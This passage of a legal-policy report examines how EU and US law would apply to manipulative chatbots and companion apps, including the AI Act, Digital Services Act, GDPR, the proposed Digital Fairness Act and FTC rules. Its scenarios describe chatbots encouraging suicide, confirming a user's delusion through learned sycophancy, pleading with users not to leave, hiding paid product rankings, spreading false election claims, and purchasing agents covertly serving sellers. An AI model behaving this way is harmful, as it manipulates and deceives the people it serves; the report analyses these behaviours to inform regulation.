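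The European Commission says that the ban applies to what the system does, even if no human intended it. A model may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because the people who rate its answers reward replies that manipulate them. But the Commission does not count manipulation as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

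A case may therefore depend largely on the company's precautions. The Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and controls for users. A company that never tested its chatbot would struggle to show that it had taken such measures. A company would also find it hard to describe pressure on users to stay as incidental if its app used that pressure as often as most of the apps De Freitas and colleagues audited.

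The Commission's reading makes sense for systems that learn, but it stretches the text. "Purposefully" adds little if a system can have a purpose that nobody gave it. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, which is hard to reconcile with its broad reading of this word. A company facing such a fine would probably ask the Court of Justice to give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning.

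It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques. The Commission treats them as a separate category and accepts that a system can deceive without anyone intending it to. But it would generally exempt a chatbot that occasionally invents facts, provided the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and the chatbot is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

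### How much harm is significant

The ban can cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The European Commission gives three examples that involve chatbots: a chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, and a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. Lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not.

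Harms can add up over time and across types. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that addictive design may cause anxiety that leads to insomnia. Short-term effects can become significant if they occur often, so an authority can consider months of conversation together. The number of people affected also matters, but the effect on each individual must be material, so a loss of ten euros by each of a million customers would probably not be enough.

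In its report, BEUC criticises the threshold for often excluding psychological harm. The Commission's examples address this directly by including emotional dependence. But the Commission accepts that psychological harm is harder to measure, and the criticism is strongest where someone has become dependent without becoming ill. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew but health did not measurably change, which shows how difficult such a case could be.

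*Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* calls for a theory of harm specific to companion AI, and proposes the term "intimacy capitalism" for how companies shape intimate relationships and profit from them. This approach could explain why cultivating dependence for profit is wrong even if the user stays healthy. But an authority would still have to meet the requirement of significant harm, so the approach is more useful as an argument for changing the law.

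### Proving what caused the harm

Someone who becomes depressed while using a companion app may also have lost a job or a partner. The company can argue that the person turned to the app because they were unhappy, and that the app didn't cause the unhappiness.

The European Commission says that a plausible causal link to harm is enough and that an authority does not have to wait for the harm to happen. The ban depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. For example, a wellness chatbot might push people to exercise without rest or water. If some users could be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, the ban would apply even though the company meant to improve their health.

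The Commission would not hold the company responsible for harm resulting from outside events it could neither foresee nor control, such as a crisis in the user's private life. This seems fair if the chatbot has no information about the crisis, but the argument is much weaker if the user has described the crisis to it every evening for a month.

An authority could use experiments, complaints and the company's internal tests to show that significant harm is likely, without proving that the chatbot injured a particular user. But evidence that a chatbot changes opinions or prolongs conversations is not enough by itself to show this.

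### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, but the Commission describes a system as manipulative if it secretly reads customers' emotions to offer a higher price when they are most likely to buy.

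A language-learning app could use subliminal techniques lawfully if it explained them and users freely agreed. By analogy, an adult could presumably ask a chatbot to nag them about smoking.

The Commission uses companion apps as examples of both banned and permitted systems. It says the ban does not cover an app whose human-like design and use of emotion make it more engaging, provided that it does not manipulate users in a way likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The app in its example of a banned system has much the same features. The two differ largely in what happens to users, so a company can't be confident from the design alone that its app is lawful. It would have to find out how the app affects people.

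### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

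Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the ban could protect many adults with serious mental illness. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as economic situations. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, so the ban excludes many of the adults to whom companion apps appeal most. Exploiting their loneliness can still breach Article 5(1)(a), but an authority must then also prove the manipulative technique and the impaired judgement.

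### Enforcement so far

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

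The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a start-up that makes AI companions and has an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

In 2026 the AI Omnibus amendments added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, still starting with manipulation and exploitation. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to an authority about a breach or go directly to court. The manipulation bans are in the same article of the Act, so people may also be able to ask a court to stop a manipulative practice. Compensation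 would still depend on other laws.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the new ban on intimate images. The ban applies if a system generates such images without consent, and it does not require proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. Legislators could ban a specific manipulative practice, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, in the same way.

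No authority appears to have brought a public case against a chatbot under the manipulation bans by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the first bans a year after they took effect, and that responsibility was spread across many bodies. Denmark's digital agency has since completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in sectors including telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The first test of the EU's AI rules, as described in October by Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users.

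### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The chatbot must make this clear by the first interaction. The duty has been in force since 2 August 2026, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also mark AI-generated output so that computers can detect it. Existing systems had a grace period for this second duty, which Jarovsky notes ended on 2 December.

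Article 50 does not require a chatbot to disclose that it is trying to sell something, change a vote or prolong a conversation. A companion app can therefore tell users that it is AI and still plead with them not to leave. Experiments have also found that an AI label alone does little to reduce persuasion.

The European Commission says that telling users they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but that a chatbot that does so may still breach Article 5(1)(a). A chatbot that hides what it is would be easier to act against. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam.

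### When the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The DSA regulates services that carry, store or help people find information from others. The two most relevant types here are online platforms and online search engines. A platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. As with the UK's Online Safety Act, a standalone chatbot fits neither definition well.

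ChatGPT searches the web, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported around 159 million, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The extra duties that come with designation apply from January 2027.

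It is less clear whether those duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. In the UK, Ofcom's register limits the ChatGPT entry to search content. By contrast, EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission relied on ChatGPT's ability to respond to questions, "including by searching the web". That wording suggests the Commission means to cover the whole service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the coming months to resolve many of the questions the designation raises.

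Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. This classification would matter to adult users because the DSA's ban on manipulative design applies only to online platforms.

A chatbot can also come under the DSA as part of another service. The Commission indicated in October 2025 that the DSA could cover large AI models integrated into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Grok, for example, is integrated into X. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different chatbots.

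| Type of chatbot | Ban on manipulative design (Article 25) | Systemic-risk duties (Articles 34 and 35) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Only if it is also an online platform | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Built into a very large social network (Grok on X) | Yes | Yes |
| Platform for user-made characters (Character.AI) | Probably, unless the company is small | Only if it reaches the user threshold and the Commission designates it |
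| Standalone companion (Replika) | Probably not | No |

### Dark patterns and systemic risks

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mainly targets dark patterns, such as repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice they have made, or making a service harder to cancel than to join. It protects adults and does not require significant harm.

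Article 25 is less useful against chatbots for at least two reasons. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt, which may include many companion apps. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface. A button labelled "stay" is clearly part of the interface, and it would be odd to treat a message asking the user to stay differently, since it has the same function. But a company could argue that the message is content.

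Article 25 also does not apply to practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. A paid companion app's plea may well be a commercial practice. If so, Article 25 might not apply, even if consumer law allowed the plea because it did not affect a purchase. The user would then have neither protection, so a court might read the exclusion more narrowly.

The DSA's systemic-risk duties are broader, but apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Their providers must assess the risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. These risks include negative effects on elections and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Because neither risk has to involve illegal content or children, the DSA requires the largest services to consider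 some lawful harms to adults. The UK Parliament removed duties concerning such harms from the draft Online Safety Bill.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and independent auditors must check compliance every year. But the company writes the risk assessment and chooses the first set of remedies. Users can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but because the duties concern the service as a whole, one harmful conversation does not prove that the company assessed its risks badly.

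### The five situations under both laws

The suicide situation is the strongest case under the AI Act. The European Commission names a chatbot that encourages suicide as an example of serious physical harm, and an authority could act before anyone died. The authority would still have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, such as presenting death as proof of the user's love. A blunt instruction to die might fit neither description. If the assistant exploited a user's long-term mental illness, Article 5(1)(b) would apply without requiring such a technique. The company's best defence would be that the reply was a rare failure of reasonable safeguards. If the assistant were ChatGPT, OpenAI would also have to address such risks under the DSA from January 2027.

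In the delusion situation, the assistant may have learned to agree with users because people rated agreeable answers highly. This closely resembles the Commission's example of manipulation that emerges from human feedback. Weeks of the assistant confirming the delusion can be considered together, and a psychotic illness may count as a disability. But the ban requires a change in behaviour, so a false belief is not enough. The case would be much stronger if the user stopped taking medication or confronted the neighbours. The company would probably argue that the illness came first, but that argument would be weaker once the user's messages showed clear signs of the illness.

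One evening's lost sleep in the goodbye situation is not significant harm. If the companion app pleaded every night and the user developed insomnia or became dependent, an authority could rely on the cumulative effect. Article 25 of the DSA does not require that much harm, but it applies only if the app is an online platform, the company running it is not exempt, and consumer law does not already cover the practice. A standalone companion app would probably fall outside the DSA altogether.

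The AI Act gives the mattress buyer almost no protection. Concealing the seller's payment may be deceptive, but a slightly worse or more expensive mattress is not significant financial harm, even if many buyers end up with one. The DSA requires online platforms to label advertisements and very large search engines to keep a public archive of them. If the assistant were ChatGPT and the recommendation counted as an advertisement, a journalist might discover the payment through the archive, but the buyer probably wouldn't learn of it when choosing a mattress.

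In the politics situation, the voter can point to a decision, because the AI Act does not require a transaction. The exemption for occasional invented facts may also not apply if the company offers the assistant as a source of election information. The main obstacle is proving harm, because a changed vote does not injure the voter's health or finances, and the Commission treats broader harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. The DSA is a better fit because it requires very large services to assess their effects on elections, even where the claims are lawful and nobody paid for them. It could lead ChatGPT to give more reliable answers in future elections, but it would not give the voter a remedy for the vote already cast.

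## EU consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law applies to standalone chatbots and small companies, and unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it does not require proof of significant harm. Its main instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which mostly protects decisions about products. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act, under which a decision to keep using a service would count as a decision about a product. The proposal, which is not yet law, would help a companion app user who stays up because the chatbot pleads with them to keep chatting.

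### What the present Directive covers

The UK's rules on unfair trading came from this Directive, so the main tests are nearly the same. An authority must show that a practice was misleading, was aggressive or fell short of professional diligence, and that it was likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. It therefore covers American and Chinese chatbot companies with customers in Europe.

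Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help in applying consumer law to chatbots. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had given a customer wrong information about his subscription. The Court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person and was unintentional. A company whose chatbot tells one user the wrong refund deadline could break the law in the same way. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but an authority must show that these biases are likely to distort behaviour in the particular situation.

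Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give individual remedies to consumers harmed by unfair practices. Unlike the UK's equivalent rights, these remedies cover misleading omissions.

### DeepSeek and the warning about false answers

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has already used these rules against a chatbot. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company behind DeepSeek, a free general assistant. The authority was concerned that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its model can "hallucinate", that is, present false or invented information as fact. It relied on the Italian Consumer Code, which puts the Directive into national law. In its view, people who don't know about the risk can't make an informed decision about using the service.

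In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case without fining DeepSeek or finding that the company had broken the law. DeepSeek had offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to notice, and the authority made those commitments binding. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can fine it and reopen the investigation.

Adults in Italy therefore got a better warning, but no compensation and no promise of more accurate answers. The warning has some value, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders could barely tell true claims from false. But a voter cannot learn from a general notice that the assistant makes mistakes which claim about a candidate is wrong. The case matters more for its scope, because the authority applied consumer law to a free chatbot without relying on a purchase. No court has tested that approach, because the company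 settled.

### Replika and the limits of data protection

The Italian case against Replika rested on data-protection law rather than consumer law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to explain clearly what it does with the data. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority acted urgently, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and later suspended the order on conditions.

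In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts the fine among the main legal actions against companion apps.

Users received none of the €5 million. The findings on legal basis and privacy notices protect adults as well as children, but neither concerns manipulation. A company can correct both faults and still let its chatbot tell users they are being unkind when they leave to go to bed.

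Under data-protection law, an authority might also object to an app that used a record of someone's depression to decide when to plead with them. Conversations with a companion app often reveal information about health or sex life, which a company generally needs explicit consent to use. The fine against Luka was not based on this rule, and the argument would not work against an app that sends every user the same plea.

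### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposal is part of a package that also includes new rules on how consumer authorities cooperate. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree to the proposal and can amend it. Neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the proposal the day after its publication. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law entered into force.

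The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law. The Commission says a regulation would reduce differences between the 27 national versions of the rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission would be able to investigate certain infringements that are widespread in the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. A companion app with users in 20 countries might then face one large investigation by the Commission.

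The proposed Act would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Article 3(3) would make it clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They regard this as a consolidation of existing interpretations of the Directive. However, a company would find it much harder to dispute the wording of a regulation in court than an interpretation, so this definition may be the most important change for chatbots.

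Article 5(3) would extend the test for vulnerable consumers beyond disability, age and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the organisation European Digital Rights (EDRi), is much less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion, emotional distress or loneliness may change how a person responds to commercial pressure.

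The wording seems to cover a recent bereavement, but ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough. An authority might have to show that a user's loneliness impaired their judgement before it could assess the app by its effect on lonely people. That would be a poor result for a law meant to deal with companies that infer people's weaknesses from their behaviour.

### The ban on manipulative interfaces

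Article 10(1) would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the maker of a standalone companion app that is not a platform.

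As with Article 25, a company might argue that a chatbot's plea is content and not part of the interface. But the Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including apps, which suggests that the way a chatbot talks could count. Users operate a companion app through conversation, so a court would have good reason to reject that distinction.

It is also unclear whether the manipulation must affect an economic decision. Article 10 mentions manipulation separately from the distortion of economic behaviour, but the word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one form of that distortion. According to the Commission's memorandum, the new rules apply only to conduct that qualifies as a commercial practice. The Act is therefore unlikely to become a general ban on manipulating adults.

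Alongside the general ban, the proposal lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would not have to prove that they affected anyone. Domínguez de Olazábal says they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, also lists creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice.

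Several of these describe things a companion app might do. If a user says goodnight and the chatbot asks them to stay three times, that looks like a repeated attempt to reverse a decision. A single plea would not count as repeated, although a company whose chatbot made one every night would have trouble defending it. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a leaked draft in which the item on notifications covered deceptive ones implying that someone had contacted the user. A message that "Anna misses you" might qualify if Anna is a chatbot, but the company could argue that the user knows Anna is one.

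The Commission could ban further dark patterns by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. It could use this power to ban emotional pressure on users who end a conversation, if the final text keeps the power and the practice counts as interface design.

### Addictive design and the off switch

According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the Digital Fairness Act and a separate proposal on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using a service on consecutive days, and certain AI interactions.

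Article 17 is the closest thing in the proposal to a rule on emotional manipulation by chatbots because it covers AI interactions. Punto Informatico reported that the leaked draft had specific provisions on chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships. But Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users turn addictive features off. It would not ban them, and they could be on by default.

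The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that its impact assessment rejected this partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She adds that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to these features. People who answer consultations are seldom typical of the public, so the figure is evidence only of what interested people wanted.

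It is technically possible to let users switch off at least some chatbot behaviour. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the warmth of an AI model directly, and a company could presumably give users a setting that stops its chatbot from asking them to stay. It is doubtful that many would use it. The people most attached to a companion may be the least willing to change its personality, and others will never open the settings. Having the behaviour off by default would protect users better, and adults who enjoy being asked to stay could still turn it on.

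Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will use an off switch as a defence against other claims. The text gives some reason to think this defence should fail. Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new digital rules automatically unfair, but this does not mean that a company that provides the switch has acted fairly in every other respect. Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the text.

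Article 29 of the proposal would also ban circumvention, meaning any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital-fairness rules, including through interface design. If a chatbot begged a user not to turn off its pleading, an authority could use this rule without showing that the plea had worked.

### Personalisation and AI agents

Adults tell chatbots a great deal that advertisers could use. Article 12 would ban traders from targeting advertisements through profiling based on sensitive categories of personal data, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions. A trader whose chatbot picked up information about a user's depression could not use it to choose advertisements for them.

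According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 omits a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Article 12 might therefore still allow an assistant to show an adult advertisements because it has inferred that they are tired or lonely, provided it does not use sensitive data. The general bans on aggressive and manipulative practices could apply, but an authority would have to prove more than under a specific ban.

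Article 13 would stop traders from using profiling to set personalised prices that are likely to harm a consumer whom they know, "with reasonable certainty", to be a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives traders a reason to avoid learning which of their customers are minors or vulnerable.

Articles 26 and 27 would regulate AI agents that make purchases. Dolejš explains that the proposal defines an automated system as software able to decide and act with legal effect, without human intervention. The rules would still cover a system if the user approves every purchase. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some, based on criteria such as a maximum price, or let the agent buy by itself, and could change this setting at any time. Before asking for approval,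 an agent would have to provide basic facts, including the price and the seller's identity.

The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. The duty to inform consumers is meant to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to serve the buyer while working for someone else. Requiring approval gives the buyer a chance to stop a bad purchase but offers little protection if the agent has already steered them.

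### Protection for adults and for minors

Some of the clearest prohibitions in the package apply only to minors. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would ban loot boxes (in-game purchases whose contents depend on chance) for minors. The strongest rule on emotional dependence is in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed separately on 17 September 2026. Companion chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The rule would also cover general conversational chatbots.

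| Subject | Proposed protection for all consumers | Additional protection for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative interfaces | General ban and ten listed dark patterns | None specific |
| Addictive features | A way to switch them off | Separate rules in the KIDS Act |
| Targeted advertising | No profiling that uses sensitive data | No profiling at all, if the trader knows the user is a minor |
| Harmful personalised prices | Banned only if the trader knows the consumer is vulnerable | Banned if the trader knows the consumer is a minor |
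| Virtual currencies | Prices also shown in real money | Off by default, with parental approval needed |
| AI agents that buy things | Choice of when the agent needs approval | None specific |
| Chatbots that simulate relationships | An off switch for certain AI interactions | No design likely to create emotional dependency (KIDS Act) |

Adults might benefit indirectly from the KIDS Act, because a company that can't reliably tell users' ages may choose one safe design for everyone. But it could instead exclude minors and leave the adult version unchanged. Roeingh asks how a provider can distinguish engagement from dependency and test for harm that emerges only over time. These questions are reasonable, but they would be no harder to answer for adults, who were the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

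### The estimated benefits and the objections

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the Act and its companion measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time, which matters for manipulation that prolongs a conversation without leading to a purchase.

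Other figures are lower. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) cites official data putting consumers' losses from problematic digital practices at €10.3 billion a year. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives a figure of at least €7.9 billion for financial harm. The Act could hardly prevent more harm than exists, so the totals probably measure different things, and lost time probably explains at least part of the gap. None of them measures how much chatbots contribute.

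Industry's main objection was that existing EU law already addressed the harms. Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued this in the public consultation, before the Commission published its text, according to Goutbeek (2025) in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but argues that the practices have spread anyway because authorities must prove unfairness through complex assessments. The EU's consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, has cited data showing that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns.

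Industry is right that the laws could overlap, since a single feature of a companion app could fall under the AI Act, the GDPR and the proposed Digital Fairness Act. But its argument that existing law is enough is weak where that law is uncertain. A company can't easily argue that consumer law already covers a chatbot's pleas for users to stay while also arguing that staying in a conversation is not a decision the law protects.

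Consumer groups mostly support the proposal and want more from it. Agustín Reyna of BEUC called it a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money. Euroconsumers said strong rules matter only if authorities enforce them. Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, said the draft did too little on financial services and would still let firms pay influencers to promote risky investments.

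The academics Albert, Sax and Helberger had asked for a more fundamental change in their May 2026 policy brief, *Digital Fairness Act*. They traced manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on keeping people engaged, and wanted the law to make exploiting digital vulnerability an explicit breach of professional diligence. Such a rule would suit companion apps better than a list of dark patterns because it could cover a new tactic before the Commission had identified it. However, companies would find it harder to predict what the rule prohibited.

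### The goodbye situation

Under the current Directive, a national authority would face a similar difficulty to the CMA in the UK. It could argue that the companion app's plea is aggressive or falls short of professional diligence, but a court might not accept that an extra hour of conversation involves a transactional decision.

The proposal would remove most of that difficulty. The authority would still have to show that the plea was unfair and likely to keep the average user in the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment supports the second point. If the app pleaded repeatedly, the authority could instead use the list of dark patterns, which requires no evidence of an effect. The user might also be able to turn the pleading off if it counts as one of the AI interactions in Article 17.

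Even then, a user is unlikely to receive any money for one lost hour. The main benefit would be an order that stops the practice, or a fine large enough to persuade other companies to stop.

### The shopping situation

The mattress buyer already has good protection in the EU. The Directive bans traders from giving search results in response to a consumer's query without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking by the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology. The trader could argue that the assistant gave advice, not search results, but this would be a weak distinction if the assistant searched for mattresses and put the paid one first. Even if the argument succeeded, the hidden payment would probably still be a misleading omission.

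The buyer could also seek a remedy for that omission, but may have lost little if the mattress was good. National law would determine whether the buyer could claim against the assistant's provider, the seller or both.

The proposal would keep these protections. Its rules on AI agents would help only if the assistant could also make the purchase, because software that only recommends a mattress does not act with legal effect. The general ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 10 might be more useful. Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a company could comply with the disclosure rules while its assistant still steered most buyers, and the ban would let an authority challenge the steering itself.

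### Delusion, suicide and politics

The proposal could help the user whose delusion the assistant confirms. If the assistant's agreement keeps the user coming back for weeks, each return may count as a transactional decision, even though the user buys nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a sycophantic model again. An authority could argue that a careful provider would have tried to prevent this. A serious mental illness would probably meet the new test of vulnerability. However, the claim would be about continued use, and the illness would matter mainly as evidence of how badly the provider had behaved.

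The suicide situation fits less well because encouraging someone to die does not normally promote a product or keep a customer. An authority might succeed if the assistant had discouraged the user from seeking help elsewhere to keep the user talking to it. Otherwise, the proposal probably does not cover the encouragement, although the Commission's memorandum mentions risks to mental and physical wellbeing.

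It does not protect the voter either, because a vote is not a decision about a product. Article 12 would stop a trader from targeting advertisements at someone based on a profile of their political opinions, but the assistant's inaccurate claims about a candidate are not advertisements.

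## US consumer protection: the FTC and state attorneys general

American consumer law can protect a chatbot user who has bought nothing. The main federal rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans deceptive or unfair practices in commerce. Much like consumer law in the UK and the EU, the ban on deception concerns people's choices about products, but the ban on unfairness depends on injury. The unfairness ban could apply when a chatbot damages an adult's health without affecting any purchase, although a lost evening or a changed vote is probably not a serious enough injury. As of early December 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appears to have brought no case over a chatbot's manipulation of adults. It has opened inquiries, and at least ten states have sued OpenAI.

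### Deception

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in its policy statement. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, judged from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

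The phrase "conduct regarding a product" may cover more than the term "transactional decision" does in UK law, since it seems to include how long someone uses a chatbot. The FTC also presumes that claims about safety are material, so a company that advertises its assistant as safe can't easily argue that the claim didn't matter to users.

If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. But the FTC does not protect people from every misunderstanding, such as its own example of a shopper who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also generally ignores obvious exaggeration, unless people would take it seriously.

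Emotional manipulation does not fit this test well. If a companion app claims it will be lonely, the company can argue that a reasonable adult knows software has no feelings. Nearly all the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to AI, though someone can know this and still believe the AI is conscious. The greater difficulty is that a plea can work on people who don't believe it. De Freitas and colleagues found that many users who stayed were just being polite, and someone who stays out of politeness may not have been deceived.

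### Unfairness

The FTC explained its test for unfairness in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means losing money or facing an unwarranted risk to health or safety, and a small harm to a large number of people can qualify. Emotional impact does not ordinarily count. The FTC left a narrow exception for extreme cases with clear evidence of tangible injury, and compared these to debt collectors' harassing late-night calls, which a federal law bans. A suicide attempt or a psychotic episode is therefore much easier to classify as substantial injury than sadness or dependence. Many heavy users of companion apps may be like the participants in Kirk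 and colleagues' trial, who grew more attached without any measurable change in their health.

An adult's choice to keep chatting seriously weakens the case for FTC action, because the agency expects consumers to look after themselves and does not second-guess unwise decisions. It intervenes when a seller unreasonably creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. One of its examples is promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, which it describes as undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. Another is a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, in which teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and refused to let a customer leave the room until the customer signed a contract.

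A companion app that sends a lonely user messages pleading with them to stay uses emotional pressure, but the user can close the app. In 1980, the FTC acknowledged that undue influence in advertising and promotion is hard to define, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

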